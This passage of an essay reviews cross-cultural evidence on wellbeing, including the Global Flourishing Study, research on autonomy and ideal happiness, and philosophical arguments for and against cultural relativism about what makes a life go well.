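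Helliwell and colleagues caution that wellbeing probably improves several of the factors thought to explain it, since happier people tend to live longer and to trust and cooperate more. Cheerfulness may also lead people to report both good friends and a good life. To check this, the researchers randomly split each country's respondents in two and used one half's answers about support, freedom, generosity and corruption to predict the other half's ladder scores. The estimates fell by less than 6%, so individual cheerfulness does not seem to explain much of the association. The test cannot rule out a habit of answering that most people in a country share.

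The larger limitation for the dispute between universalists and relativists is that the model gives each factor a single weight for the whole world. It assumes that the same increase in social support goes with the same gain in Denmark and in Nepal. The model's good fit shows that this assumption is not badly wrong overall, which supports universalism, but the fit would not reveal whether people in one country care twice as much about freedom as people in another. Helliwell and colleagues do allow for regions that score higher or lower than the factors predict. Latin American countries score about 0.50 points higher, for which they mention family life as a possible reason, and South East Asian countries score about 0.30 lower. Income also seems less essential in some places than the model suggests. In *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with very low incomes*, Galbraith,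 Barrington-Leigh and colleagues (2024) found an average life satisfaction of 6.8 out of 10 across 19 such communities.

### What holds across the Global Flourishing Study's 22 countries

Testing whether the weights differ requires analysing each country separately. *The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) did this with nationally representative samples totalling 202,898 people from 22 countries and territories. According to *The psychometric network of individual flourishing across nationally representative samples*, GDP per person in these places ranges from $1,326 in Tanzania to $80,412 in the United States, but none counts as a low-income country.

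VanderWeele and colleagues' main outcome is the average of twelve answers on a scale from 0 to 10, two each about happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and finances. They accept that ideas of the good vary with culture, but they think people agree enough on these six to start measuring. Some philosophers would object that character is a matter of morality rather than wellbeing, and that money is only a means to living well.

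The direction of the differences is often the same everywhere, but their size varies enormously.

| Comparison, in points on the 0–10 index | Largest difference | Smallest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Employed compared with unemployed | +1.50 (United States) | +0.09 (Kenya) |
| Married compared with divorced | +0.92 (Israel) | +0.10 (Argentina) |
| Attending religious services more than weekly compared with never | +2.33 (Hong Kong) | +0.15 (India) |
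| Family lived comfortably in childhood compared with "got by" | +0.70 (Hong Kong) | −0.05 (Nigeria) |
| Family found it very difficult in childhood compared with "got by" | −0.92 (Turkey) | 0.00 (Sweden) |

Every figure in the right-hand column is small enough that the true difference could be zero. VanderWeele and colleagues describe several of these patterns as universal, which is fair if it means no country clearly shows the opposite pattern. But if an unemployed Kenyan loses a tenth of a point and an unemployed American loses a point and a half, they are hardly in the same position. The word "unemployed" may also describe a rather different life in places where many people live by casual work.

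Some of the gap comes from the choice of questions. Two of the twelve ask how often people worry about living expenses or about safety, food and housing, so anyone who has lost a wage is likely to score lower on them. The questions about character may also favour people who go to religious services, if their religion teaches them to see themselves as doing good in all circumstances. VanderWeele and colleagues found generally similar results without the financial questions, so including those questions probably doesn't seriously distort the results for employment.

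Other patterns reverse between countries. More educated people report higher flourishing in most countries but lower flourishing in Hong Kong and Australia. Men score 0.39 points higher than women in Brazil but 0.26 points lower in Japan. Flourishing rises with age in Sweden and the United States, falls with age in Poland and Tanzania, and is lowest in middle age in India and Kenya. Married people report higher flourishing than single people in most countries, but score 0.39 points lower in India and 0.35 points lower in Tanzania.

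The last result could have an explanation other than Indian or Tanzanian ideas about marriage, because these comparisons take one characteristic at a time and single people are usually younger. In Tanzania the young do better than the old, so single people there might score higher even if marriage made no difference to anyone. A reversed correlation may reflect who belongs to a group rather than a difference in what makes lives go well.

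The childhood results come from models that consider about thirteen aspects of people's backgrounds together, so they are somewhat better evidence about causes. Adults who reported abuse in childhood scored 0.34 points lower on average, and those who had felt like outsiders scored 0.26 lower. Both associations were negative everywhere VanderWeele and colleagues could examine them, though interviewers did not ask about abuse in Israel. These are about the most universal findings in the study, and they fit Doyal and Gough's claim that people need a secure childhood. The answers depend on memory, and unhappy adults may remember their childhoods as worse than they were. VanderWeele and colleagues calculate that an unmeasured cause would need to be quite strongly related to both abuse and later flourishing to explain the result away.

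The associations between early experiences and adult wellbeing vary by outcome and by country. People who had suffered abuse were more likely as adults to volunteer, give to charity and help strangers, but they reported showing less love and care to others. A parent's death was more strongly associated with adults' sense of meaning in Spain and Nigeria than in Australia or Japan. Religious attendance at age 12 was associated with higher adult flourishing in most countries, by as much as 1.02 points in Poland, but the estimates for Kenya, South Africa and Tanzania were slightly negative and could be zero. VanderWeele and colleagues suggest that declining religiosity may be a large part of why people in many rich countries report less meaning and weaker relationships, but they say they cannot establish this from their data.

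The choice of outcome also changes which countries appear to do well. Indonesia has the highest average on the flourishing index and Japan the lowest, but on the ladder in the latest *World Happiness Report*, Japan is 61st and Indonesia 87th. Differences in the surveys, in how people answer, and in the question itself may each explain part of this. *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril's Ladder* (Padgett, Felton and colleagues, 2026) compared the ladder with a question about life satisfaction, using the same respondents. In all 22 countries, answers about satisfaction were more closely related to the other eleven parts of the index than ladder answers were.

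In Padgett and colleagues' averages by topic, life satisfaction had a correlation of 0.52 with meaning, 0.46 with relationships and 0.34 with finances. For the ladder, the figures were 0.41, 0.36 and 0.33, so finances correlated with it nearly as strongly as relationships did. Padgett and colleagues also cite qualitative research by Nilsson and colleagues, which suggests that people who answer the ladder question think mainly about money and status. Tay and Diener report that basic needs matter most for life evaluation, but this may be partly because they measured it with a ladder.

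The average correlation between satisfaction and the rest of a person's life also varies by country, from 0.24 in Kenya to 0.72 in Hong Kong. This could mean that Kenyans judge their lives by things that the index leaves out. The gap could also arise if people in Hong Kong tend to pick similar numbers for every question, since all twelve answers there are unusually closely related to one another.

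Bialowolski, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Differences in Multi-Dimensional Well-Being Among Factory Workers*, surveyed production workers in six countries, so differences in occupation are less likely to explain the results. They compared how each group's scores ranked across six domains, because they thought rankings were easier to interpret than the scores themselves. Close relationships ranked first in Cambodia and China but fifth in the United States. Age and sex may explain some of this difference, since the Cambodian workers were mostly women and averaged about 25 years old, while the Americans were mostly men and averaged 45. The ratings also do not show how much relationships contribute to wellbeing.

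Nearly all of this evidence comes from a single round of interviews. The Global Flourishing Study is now following the same people over time, which should make it easier to tell whether a new job or a marriage comes before or after a change in wellbeing. *Cohort update* (Padgett, Cowden and colleagues, 2026) describes the study's second and third waves.

### Autonomy

Relativists are more likely to dispute that people everywhere need autonomy than that they need food, which relativists rarely deny. *The Contribution of Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction to Psychological Well-Being* summarises the objection that autonomy is a preoccupation of Western intellectuals and matters little to people in the East, for whom relatedness is more important. If so, feeling autonomous should correlate much more strongly with wellbeing in the United States than in China.

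Most psychologists who have tested the link between needs and wellbeing across countries use Ryan and Deci's sense of autonomy, on which a person is autonomous when she endorses what she does. For *Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction, Need Frustration, and Need Strength Across Four Cultures*, Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues (2015) surveyed 1,051 people with an average age of 20 in China, Belgium, the United States and Peru. Those whose needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness were better satisfied reported more vitality and satisfaction with life, and those whose needs were frustrated reported more symptoms of depression. *A Validation Study of the Work Need Satisfaction Scale* reports that cultural background did not change the link between need satisfaction and wellbeing.

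Chen and colleagues also asked how much people wanted each need satisfied. This made no difference to the link between need satisfaction and wellbeing, so people who cared little about autonomy seemed to benefit just as much from having it. *Two Generations of Mother-Child Relationships* mentions a survey in which Russian teachers and other education workers valued autonomy less than relatedness or competence. Given Chen and colleagues' finding, they may still be worse off without it.

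In *Need Satisfaction and Well-Being*, Church, Katigbak and colleagues (2013) compared students in eight countries. Students in Japan, China, Malaysia and the Philippines reported lower need satisfaction on average than students in the other four. But in all eight countries, students with more satisfied needs reported greater wellbeing, to a similar degree. In *General Need for Autonomy and Subjective Well-Being*, Yu, Levesque-Bristol and Maeda (2018) combined many earlier studies from the United States and East Asia and found a positive association between autonomy and subjective wellbeing, of about the same strength in both regions.

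These results support universalism, but less strongly than they appear to. Many of the participants were students, who are likely to have more in common across countries than farmers or grandmothers do. But a newer review, *Understanding psychological flourishing across the lifespan*, reports that flourishing was more strongly associated with relational wellbeing in collectivist settings and with personal autonomy and self-actualisation in individualist ones. *Two Generations of Mother-Child Relationships* likewise calls the benefits of supporting adolescents' autonomy unclear in collectivist cultures, citing a comparison of the United States and Ghana. Part of the disagreement may be verbal, since "personal autonomy and self-actualisation" suggests a person making her own way in life, which is much more than endorsing what one does.

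The same ambiguity affects the best-known experiment on the relativist side. Iyengar and Lepper (1999), in *Rethinking the Value of Choice*, gave word puzzles to Anglo American and Asian American children. Some children chose which puzzles to do, and others were told that the experimenter or their mother had chosen for them. The Anglo American children were most motivated when they had chosen for themselves, and the Asian American children when they believed their mothers had chosen.

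This is strong evidence against the idea that everyone does best by choosing alone, but much weaker evidence against Ryan and Deci, who can reply that a child who trusts her mother may fully endorse the mother's choice. This reply can be tested, because it implies that children will be less motivated when a choice is imposed on them. Consistent with this, the Asian American children were less motivated when a stranger chose than when they chose for themselves. The experiment also involved only children in the United States and a low-stakes task, so it provides little evidence about whether an adult in Japan would want her mother to choose her husband.

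*Autonomy or Dependence – or Both?* (Devine, Camfield and Gough, 2008) draws on research in Bangladesh to argue that people there exercise autonomy, often within relationships of dependence. Someone may depend on a powerful patron or an older relative and pursue her own aims through that relationship. Gough co-developed the theory of human need, so he had some stake in finding autonomy in Bangladesh. Still, the paper shows why a questionnaire that treats dependence as the opposite of autonomy would miss much of this autonomy. It also raises the question of how free someone is to leave a patron she relies on for her living, even if she endorses the arrangement.

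Helliwell and colleagues' measure of freedom has a similar problem. It records whether people are satisfied with their freedom to choose what they do with their lives, so a woman who has adapted to having very few options would count as free, while a man with many options who wanted more would not. When Helliwell and colleagues add emotions to their model, the estimate for freedom falls by about half. They take this to mean that freedom improves people's lives largely by improving how they feel, although cheerful people may also be more satisfied with whatever freedom they have.

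On present evidence, people in most cultures probably do better when they endorse what they are doing. Whether they do better with more options or when they decide without their families appears to depend much more on where and how they live.

### What a positive correlation everywhere proves

If meeting some need goes with greater wellbeing in every country surveyed, this counts against the more extreme kind of relativism about the causes of wellbeing. If culture could make any way of life good for people, we would expect hungry or friendless people to be more contented than others in some countries, but none of these surveys show this. A consistent association also makes it less likely that the need is merely something Western theorists value.

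A positive correlation between meeting a need and wellbeing in every country does not prove that meeting the need improves people's lives, since happier people may find it easier to make friends or keep a job. It also does not show that the need matters equally everywhere. Bialowolski and colleagues distinguish a universalist approach, on which the same needs drive wellbeing in all cultures, from a mixed approach, on which the needs are the same but their importance varies. The correlation would be positive in every country under either approach.

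The difference between the two approaches becomes important when people must choose between things that are good for them. If money and closeness to family both correlate with wellbeing in Manila and in Stockholm, that does not help a nurse in Manila decide whether to take a better-paid job in Stockholm. She would need to know how much each contributes to the wellbeing of someone like her, and even a correlation for the Philippines alone is a poor guide to that.

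Researchers running an international survey have to ask everyone the same questions, so they will tend to find that the things they ask about matter to people in many places. A good that only one people recognises, such as a duty to particular ancestors or a tie to a particular valley, will not appear in the results, however much it matters to that people.

These data show what is correlated with a good life, but not what a good life consists of. People who answer the Cantril ladder question decide for themselves what the best possible life would be. They still place themselves lower when they lack food or friends, which gives universalism some support. But two people who both answer "eight" may have quite different ideas of the best possible life.

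## Evidence that cultures hold different ideals of happiness

Interviewers who use the Cantril ladder don't ask people what they imagine as the best possible life. To try to find out, cultural psychologists ask people how happy they would like to be, which feelings they want, and whether they think of their own life or their family's when they judge happiness. If the answers differ a lot between cultures, a government that treats more satisfaction as better everywhere may be judging some people by an ideal they don't share.

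### The feelings people want

The psychologist Jeanne Tsai distinguishes the feelings people have from the feelings they want to have, which she calls ideal affect. Suppose two nurses feel equally anxious at work, but one wishes she felt calm and the other wishes she felt excited. A survey of their actual feelings would not show this difference.

*Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* (Krys, Kostoula and colleagues, 2024) summarises findings by Tsai and others that people in Confucian societies want fewer high-arousal feelings, such as excitement, and more low-arousal ones, such as contentment, than people in WEIRD societies do. They also tend to value a balance of pleasure and pain over as much pleasure as possible. Close family ties probably don't explain the preference for low-arousal feelings. *Happiness around the world* (Gardiner, Lee and colleagues, 2020) cites a study in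 which Mexicans preferred high-arousal positive feelings and Hong Kong Chinese preferred low-arousal ones, although psychologists usually describe both societies as collectivist.

Most people in the West, as in East Asia, say they would prefer a calm life to an exciting one. In 2020 Gallup asked people in 116 countries and territories which they would prefer, and Malay Mail (2021) reports that 72% chose calm, 16% chose excitement and 10% chose both. According to ABC17 News, 85% of people in East Asia chose calm, as did 82% in Latin America, 75% in the United States and Canada, and 68% in Western Europe. Lomas pointed out that the pandemic may have made calm more appealing that year, but the preference has lasted. *Is Your Life in Balance?*, from NYU School of Global Public Health, reports that more than 74% preferred calm, based on data from over 140 countries.

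The gap between East Asia and North America is in the direction Tsai's work would predict, but it is only ten percentage points, and a large majority in both regions wants calm. The Latin American figure is harder to reconcile with the finding about Mexicans, though the two questions differ, since someone can want a calm life with plenty of exciting evenings. Circumstances may matter too. The World Happiness Foundation's *Insights from the First Global Survey of Balance and Harmony* reports that the countries where the preference for calm was strongest were mostly in Africa, and suggests that people in poorer places may want calm because they have less of it.

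### How much happiness people would choose

Research on ideal affect had mostly compared two or three countries at a time, always including the United States. In *How Much Is Enough in a Perfect World?*, Hornsey, Bain and colleagues (2018) studied more goods in more countries to test the assumption that people would take as much as possible of any good thing if nothing stood in the way. They expected it to hold least well in what they call holistic cultures, where people tend to think that good and bad come together, that circumstances keep changing, and that a person is part of a larger whole. People who expect sorrow to follow joy, for example, have less reason to aim for joy alone.

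Hornsey and colleagues classed a place as holistic if its main influences were Buddhism, Confucianism, Hinduism, Jainism or Taoism. They did not measure holistic thinking directly. Their first study had 2,392 participants in nine places, of which China, Hong Kong, India and Japan counted as holistic. The second covered 27 places and added Singapore and South Korea to the holistic group. The abstract gives 6,239 participants for the second study, but the method section gives a final sample of 5,650 after removing people who failed an attention check.

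Participants chose their ideal levels of happiness, pleasure, freedom, health and self-esteem on scales from 0 to 100. On the happiness scale, 0 meant only sadness and 100 meant only happiness. They also wrote down their ideal IQ and how long they would like to live, first if they aged normally and then if a pill kept them young.

| What people would choose | Study 1: holistic | Study 1: other | Study 2: holistic | Study 2: other |
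|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the five 0–100 ideals | 74.4 | 80.0 | 71.8 | 78.2 |
| IQ | 118 | 127 | 125 | 128 |
| Median lifespan with normal ageing | 85 | 90 | 85 | 90 |
| Median lifespan with eternal youth | 100 | 150 | 100 | 150 |

The gap on the five ideals was about six points. In a model that allowed for differences between individual countries, it was 0.38 standard deviations in the first study and 0.39 in the second, which Hornsey and colleagues call small to medium. If the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from a non-holistic culture would give a higher answer than one from a holistic culture about 61% of the time.

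Hardly anyone in either group wanted the maximum of everything. Average ideals were mostly between 70 and 80, and in the first study fewer than one person in ten chose 100 for happiness, while more than a third chose it for health. The wording probably explains some of this, since choosing 100 for happiness meant never being sad, even at a friend's funeral. Paul Bain, one of the researchers, says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Scientists Look Beyond the WEIRD World of Happiness* that most people want more happiness than sadness but don't want to eliminate sadness.

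Participants also described their ideal society, choosing levels of things like morality, equality of opportunity and safety from crime. The two groups hardly differed. Their averages in the first study were 71.2 and 72.6, and in the second they differed reliably on only two of the nine items, freedom and creativity. So people in holistic cultures ask for less for themselves, but they don't seem to want less of every good thing.

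This could mean that they really want less, or that they think it would be immodest to ask for more. Hornsey and colleagues suggest that people who see themselves as part of a larger whole become humble about their share, though they also consider that an ideal society may have been harder to imagine. The psychologist Yukiko Uchida says in the same Association for Psychological Science article that people in Japan avoid seeking more and more happiness partly because it could harm others. On her account, this restraint is part of the ideal. A sceptic could reply that people who hold back for the sake of others may still think that more happiness would be better for themselves.

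Hornsey and colleagues argue that a habit of avoiding the ends of rating scales cannot explain their results, because the difference also appeared when participants wrote in their own numbers. The evidence from IQ is fairly weak, since the gap shrank from eight points to three in the second study and was no longer statistically reliable once the researchers allowed for differences between countries. The lifespan results were the same in both studies, but some participants may have been thinking about what was realistic. In the first study, the median ideal lifespan with normal ageing was 75 years in India and 95 in the United States, which partly reflects life expectancy in those countries. Indonesians had some of the highest ideals on the 0–100 scales, yet their median ideal lifespan was only 80.

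Hornsey and colleagues also checked whether collectivism, rather than holistic thinking, explained the gap in ideals. Collectivism did not predict the average of the five ideals in either study. The Philippines and Indonesia, which are collectivist but not holistic by the researchers' criteria, had the third and fourth highest averages of the 27 places.

Averages vary widely within the holistic group. In the second study, South Korea had the lowest average of any country, at 64.4, but China's was 78.7, above those of Ireland, France, Sweden and Germany. Country averages also changed between the two studies. Chile's fell from 79.5 to 74.7 and Peru's from 79.3 to 74.9, and these drops are nearly as large as the gap between the two groups of cultures. The general pattern is therefore more reliable than any one country's score.

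### How satisfied an ideal person would be

Krys and colleagues studied ideals of happiness through life satisfaction. They reanalysed a survey of 7,167 people in 41 countries that Ed Diener and colleagues published in 2000, along with a newer survey of 12,819 people in 49 countries. Their abstract gives a total of 61 countries, but their tables list up to 66. The newer survey comes from the *Happiness Meanders* project, whose collaborators recruited people through academic networks and aimed for about 200 in each country, so its samples are not nationally representative.

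In both surveys, participants rated their own lives on the Satisfaction with Life Scale, which has five statements, such as that one's living conditions are excellent. They then rated how much "the ideal or perfect person" would agree with each statement. In the newer survey, answers ran from 1 (the statement does not describe this person at all) to 9 (it describes them exactly), and Krys and colleagues treat a 7 as "very happy".

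In the newer survey, the average ideal was 7.45 in Northwestern European countries and 6.51 elsewhere. At least 84% of people in Germany and Iceland put the ideal at "very happy" or higher. In Japan, Bhutan, Ghana, Nigeria and Pakistan, at least 70% put it lower.

Krys and colleagues report a difference of 1.93 standard deviations between Northwestern Europe and the rest. This figure is not comparable with the gap Hornsey and colleagues found, even though it is about five times as large. Krys and colleagues measured the difference against the variation between country averages, which is much smaller than the variation between people that Hornsey and colleagues used. If individual answers had a standard deviation of 1.8 points, for example, the 0.94-point gap in Krys and colleagues' data would be only about half a standard deviation.

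Most people everywhere still want to be fairly happy. In the newer survey, 97% of participants put the ideal at "a little happy" or above, but only about 15% chose the maximum. More than 70% had an ideal higher than their actual level of happiness. The dispute is about how much happiness is enough, and these figures don't support the idea that some cultures are indifferent to it.

The ideal level of satisfaction was higher in countries that were more individualistic, educated, technologically advanced, rich and democratic. A combined measure of these WEIRD characteristics correlated at 0.56 with the ideal level, or 0.51 after Krys and colleagues controlled for actual satisfaction. They conclude that high ideals of happiness are characteristic of WEIRD societies.

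That conclusion seems too broad. In their chart of the newer survey, the United States is in the middle, close to China, and Australia is near the bottom. The results also conflict with those of Hornsey and colleagues. Germany is close to the top in Krys and colleagues' survey and Brazil is in the lower half, but Hornsey and colleagues found the highest averages in Mexico and Brazil, and their German average of 72.2 was close to Japan's 71.1. In both studies, ideals are comparatively low in Japan, South Korea and Hong Kong, so the evidence for a difference is stronger there than for the West as a whole.

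The studies may disagree because Hornsey and colleagues asked people what they would choose for themselves, while Krys and colleagues asked about a perfect person. Krys and colleagues acknowledge that people may have described how a person ought to be rather than how they would like to be. Someone who admires constant self-improvement might expect a perfect person never to be fully satisfied. One of the five statements says that the person has the important things they want in life. A devout Buddhist might give this a low rating because she thinks an ideal person would be free of such wants, and it would be odd to conclude that she has a low ideal of happiness.

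People may also base their ideals on the lives they know. In the newer survey, countries' actual and ideal satisfaction correlated at 0.83. High ideals might encourage people to improve their lives, but it is at least as plausible that people who have rarely seen a very satisfied person set a lower ideal. If so, some low ideals may be adaptive preferences. Latin America does not fit this explanation neatly, because people there report high satisfaction but lower ideals than people in Northwestern Europe.

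It matters for policy whether a low ideal is a genuine standard or a result of low expectations. When Japanese students reported lower life satisfaction than students elsewhere, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) told the Japanese government to address it. Krys and colleagues object that the students' scores were above the midpoint and that the OECD had not considered whether people in Japan aim for less. This is a fair objection to ranking countries by satisfaction alone, but it doesn't show that the students were doing well. Pressure at school could lower both their satisfaction and their idea of how satisfied anyone can be.

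### Happiness as one component among several

Krys and colleagues use these results to argue against what they call the narrow model of subjective wellbeing, which equates it with happiness, understood as satisfaction and good feelings. In this model, meaning, harmony and spirituality contribute to subjective wellbeing only if they make people happier. A nurse who finds her work deeply meaningful but is only moderately happy therefore has only moderate subjective wellbeing.

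In their broad model, subjective wellbeing is a person's sense of living a good life, and happiness is only one of its components. The others may include meaning (a sense that one's life matters), harmony (a sense of balance) and spirituality (a sense of connection with a greater power). The components form a network in which a change in one usually, but not always, moves the others in the same direction. For example, exhausting work for others might increase a person's sense of meaning but reduce her happiness. How much each component matters can vary between people, cultures and historical periods.

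Krys and colleagues' example of someone who gives up happiness for family harmony is much like that of the woman who turned down a job abroad for her parents. In the narrow model, staying home improves her subjective wellbeing only if it makes her happier. In the broad model, staying can improve it even if she is less happy, as long as harmony matters more to her sense of living well than happiness does.

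Their evidence on ideals supports the broad model only indirectly, because they asked how much life satisfaction an ideal person would have, not how much meaning or harmony. The low ideal of satisfaction in Bhutan could reflect people there putting spirituality first, or it could reflect modest ideals about everything. Hornsey and colleagues' results suggest that the second possibility deserves attention, since people in holistic cultures chose lower levels of every personal good in the survey.

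Krys and colleagues also cite a study of 132 countries by Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener, which found that people in happier countries tended to report less meaning in their lives (a correlation of −0.33). If meaning were merely a source of happiness, one would expect a positive correlation. But this correlation is between countries, so it doesn't show whether happier people within a country find less meaning. The happier countries also differ from the others in wealth and religion.

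Someone who holds the narrow model could accept all of this and say that people want other things besides wellbeing. Krys and colleagues avoid this reply by defining subjective wellbeing as a sense of living a good life, which covers almost anything people value in their own lives. But this definition makes it harder to say that the woman gave up some of her own wellbeing for her parents' sake, which is how some people in her position would describe their choice.

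### A conjecture about climate

Krys and colleagues suggest that the differences in ideals arose from differences in climate. They propose that people who faced little disease, drought or disaster had spare time and resources to enjoy life, and so came to value great happiness. They think Northwestern Europe was especially fortunate because the Gulf Stream makes its winters up to 10°C warmer than is usual at that latitude. The coldest month averages about 3°C in Paris and −18°C in Vladivostok, although Paris is further north.

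Across 63 countries, a combined measure of mild, well-watered climate, low historical disease levels and low risk of natural disasters correlated at 0.53 with ideal life satisfaction. Krys and colleagues found that WEIRD characteristics could account for nearly all of this correlation. They consider this consistent with the idea that favorable environments produced WEIRD societies, which in turn produced high ideals of happiness.

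This remains a conjecture. The measures of climate and WEIRD characteristics are so closely related that the analysis can't show which, if either, produced the ideals. Neighbouring countries share religions, trade and political history as well as weather, so 63 countries provide much less than 63 independent tests. Krys and colleagues acknowledge that the role of religion still needs study.

Present-day income may be part of the explanation. In both of Hornsey and colleagues' studies, people who thought their household income was above their country's average had slightly higher ideals, and the gap between holistic and other cultures was wider among people with lower incomes. If money raises people's ideals, there is less need to look for a cause in the distant past, but the relationship with income was weak.

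Krys and colleagues warn that high ideals of happiness may have downsides. Countries with higher ideals also tend to have more alcohol use and more bipolar disorder. When they controlled for WEIRD characteristics, the association with alcohol disappeared, and the one with bipolar disorder weakened but remained. They caution that these comparisons between countries do not show that people who aim for great happiness are the ones who drink or fall ill. Countries with more psychiatrists may also record more bipolar disorder.

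### Happiness that includes other people

People in different cultures may also mean different things by happiness. Gardiner and colleagues cite a study in which Koreans were more likely than Americans to mention family when asked what they associated with the word. If the meaning differs, a questionnaire developed in one country may work badly in another.

To test this, Gardiner and colleagues gave two questionnaires to 15,368 people, mostly students, in 63 countries. The Subjective Happiness Scale, developed in the United States, has four questions, including one on whether people are more or less happy than their peers. The Interdependent Happiness Scale, developed in Japan, has nine questions. They cover harmony with other people and freedom from worry, and people also score higher if they are about as happy and successful as those around them.

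Gardiner and colleagues then measured how consistent the answers to each questionnaire were within each country. If people who agree with one statement on a scale tend to agree with the rest, the scale is probably measuring a single thing. On their main measure, where 1 is perfect consistency, both scales averaged 0.84 worldwide. The American scale scored 0.90 in Western Europe but only 0.72 in Africa, and it was less consistent in countries less similar to the United States. The Japanese scale varied less, from 0.87 in East Asia to 0.81 in Africa, and its consistency was unrelated to how WEIRD a country was.

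These results suggest that the American idea of happiness applies less well across cultures, but one awkwardly worded question may be partly responsible. The scale has only four questions, so one bad question can affect the results a lot. This one asks people how much they resemble those who are generally not very happy, so a happy person has to give a low number. It fitted poorly with the rest of the scale even in the United States, and in Kenya, Vietnam and Pakistan it had almost nothing in common with the other three questions. Gardiner and colleagues recommend dropping it.

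The two kinds of happiness are also closely related. After correcting for measurement error, Gardiner and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.78 across regions, so people who were happy in the American sense were usually happy in the Japanese sense too. The correlation was lowest in the English-speaking West (0.66) and East Asia (0.70), and reached 0.85 in Africa and Eastern Europe. Psychologists have mostly compared Americans with East Asians, so they may have overestimated how much the two kinds of happiness differ elsewhere.

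Both questionnaires still ask people about their own lives. *Happiness Meanders*, which has 12,361 sets of answers, also includes versions about the family's life.

| Whose life | Satisfaction | Interdependent happiness |
|---|---|---|
| One's own | The conditions of your life are excellent | Your life is as happy as the lives of people around you |
| The family's | The conditions of your family's life are excellent | Your family's life is as happy as the lives of other families around you |

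A mother who has lost her job might rate her own life low but her family's high because her children are thriving. The researchers behind the dataset want to know whether such differences change how countries compare. Individualist countries tend to score well on the usual questions, which ask people how satisfied they are with their own lives. The researchers expect this advantage to shrink when the questions are about families or harmony, which would suggest that part of it comes from the choice of question.

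Participants also answered all four versions for an ideal or perfect person, so the data could show whether people with modest ideals for their own satisfaction have higher ones for their families. That would help distinguish general modesty from a preference for shared happiness. No one has yet systematically studied the gap between people's actual and ideal answers.

Many people think about their lives in terms of their family, and questions about the family suit them, but the answers may not measure the respondent's own wellbeing. A woman who rates her own life a six and her family's an eight may mean that her relatives are better off than she is. The eight measures her own wellbeing only if her good includes theirs. The score also depends on which family member answers. A father may rate his family's life as excellent when his daughter, who is saving up to leave home, would rate it much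 lower.

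## The philosophical and anthropological case for relativism

Even if people in Japan and Germany hold different ideals of happiness, relativists need a further argument to show that different things are good for people in the two countries. Philosophers, anthropologists and psychologists have offered several.

### Goods that exist only within a practice

In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre describes a child who learns chess because an adult rewards her with sweets. As long as she cares only about the sweets, she has every reason to cheat. Later she may come to care about what chess itself offers, such as a particular kind of strategic imagination. She could get sweets in many other ways, but she can get this good only by playing chess or a similar game. People who have never played are poor judges of it. MacIntyre calls such goods internal to a practice. A practice,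 in his sense, is roughly a cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence.

Relativists can extend the argument to whole ways of life. A man can defend his honour only where people recognise a code of honour, and a woman can fulfil a daughter's duty to mourn her father only where people share an understanding of what daughters owe their fathers. If such goods are part of what makes a life go well, and not just ways of becoming contented, then lives in one culture can go well in ways that are impossible in another.

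The anthropologist Richard Shweder, who did much of his fieldwork in the Hindu temple town of Bhubaneswar in eastern India, distinguishes between ethics of autonomy, community and divinity. In an ethics of divinity, people are spiritual beings who must keep themselves pure, so eating the wrong food can degrade someone even if it harms nobody.

*Particulars of Well-Being* (Flanagan, Letourneau and Zhao 2019) introduces 16 papers on such traditions. In Hindu, Andean, Zulu, Maya and Aztec thought, people live well only if they are on good terms with "invisible neighbors", such as gods, dead ancestors or a living earth. Koreans prize *nunchi*, the skill of reading what others feel but do not say. All 16 papers conclude that some of the goods that make for wellbeing are internal to particular traditions. This unanimity is weak evidence, though, because the call for papers was for work on traditions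 that challenge the search for features of wellbeing that all cultures share.

A universalist might reply that these are only satisfiers in Doyal and Gough's sense, so *nunchi* is a local form of social skill and an offering to an ancestor is a local way of feeling close to others. But this leaves out what people care about. A man who makes an offering to his grandfather wants to honour his grandfather, and phoning a friend would not be a substitute even if it left him feeling just as close to someone.

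The relativist seems right about that, but the argument still supports only a weaker claim than relativism. Someone who thinks everyone needs to love somebody can accept that people love different people. Similarly, a universalist can hold that taking part in worthwhile practices is good for everyone while accepting that the practices vary.

The word "worthwhile" also matters, because a practice can have internal goods without being good for anyone. A man who killed his opponent in a duel may have gained a kind of honour he could not have gained otherwise, but it is doubtful that his life went better for it. Some internal goods also depend on beliefs about the world, which may be false. If the dead cannot receive offerings, the man who makes them to his grandfather has not done what he set out to do for him. A relativist could say that the good lies in the rite and the memory, but many people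 who make such offerings would disagree.

MacIntyre and Shweder both stop short of relativism. In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), MacIntyre argues that a tradition can fail by its own standards, and that its followers may discover that a rival tradition explains the failure better than they can. Shweder calls his view "universalism without the uniformity". He thinks that there are many objectively valuable ends, but that they conflict, so no culture can fully pursue them all.

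### Individualism in accounts that look neutral

The psychologist John Chambers Christopher argues in *Situating Psychological Well-Being* (1999) that any account of psychological wellbeing rests on some culture's moral outlook, and that the leading accounts rest on Western individualism. He thinks that existing attempts to describe wellbeing in neutral terms and let each culture fill in the details have failed.

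He criticises Ryff's measure of psychological wellbeing, among others. Ryff describes people with high autonomy as resisting social pressure and judging themselves by their own standards, and people with low autonomy as worrying about others' expectations and relying on others' judgement in important decisions. The woman who turned down a job abroad for her parents' sake might well score low. But where people regard attention to others' expectations as part of growing up, her score could be a sign of maturity.

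Questions about life satisfaction let people apply whatever standards they like, but Christopher argues that the questions are still individualist, because they make the individual's own verdict decisive. In some traditions, a teacher or an elder would be a better judge of how someone's life is going.

In *Positive Psychology, Ethnocentrism, and the Disguised Ideology of Individualism* (2008), Christopher, writing with Sarah Hickinbottom, extends the criticism to positive psychology, the study of strengths and happiness that Seligman helped to found. They argue that its researchers assume a Western picture of the self as separate from other people and present the results as neutral science. Lomas, who works in the field, accepts much of this. He says that positive psychologists drew heavily on North American "expressive individualism" for their version of happiness and presented it as universal.

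The psychologist Blaine Fowers makes a similar point about four well-known models of flourishing, by Seligman, Ryff, VanderWeele and Diener. In *Is There a “There” There?* (2021), he notes that their creators all worked at elite American universities, claimed that the models applied to everyone, and went straight to writing questionnaires. They have since translated the questionnaires for use in countries such as Egypt, Turkey and China. Fowers sees this as progress, but translating a questionnaire broadens the sample without changing the idea of flourishing behind the questions.

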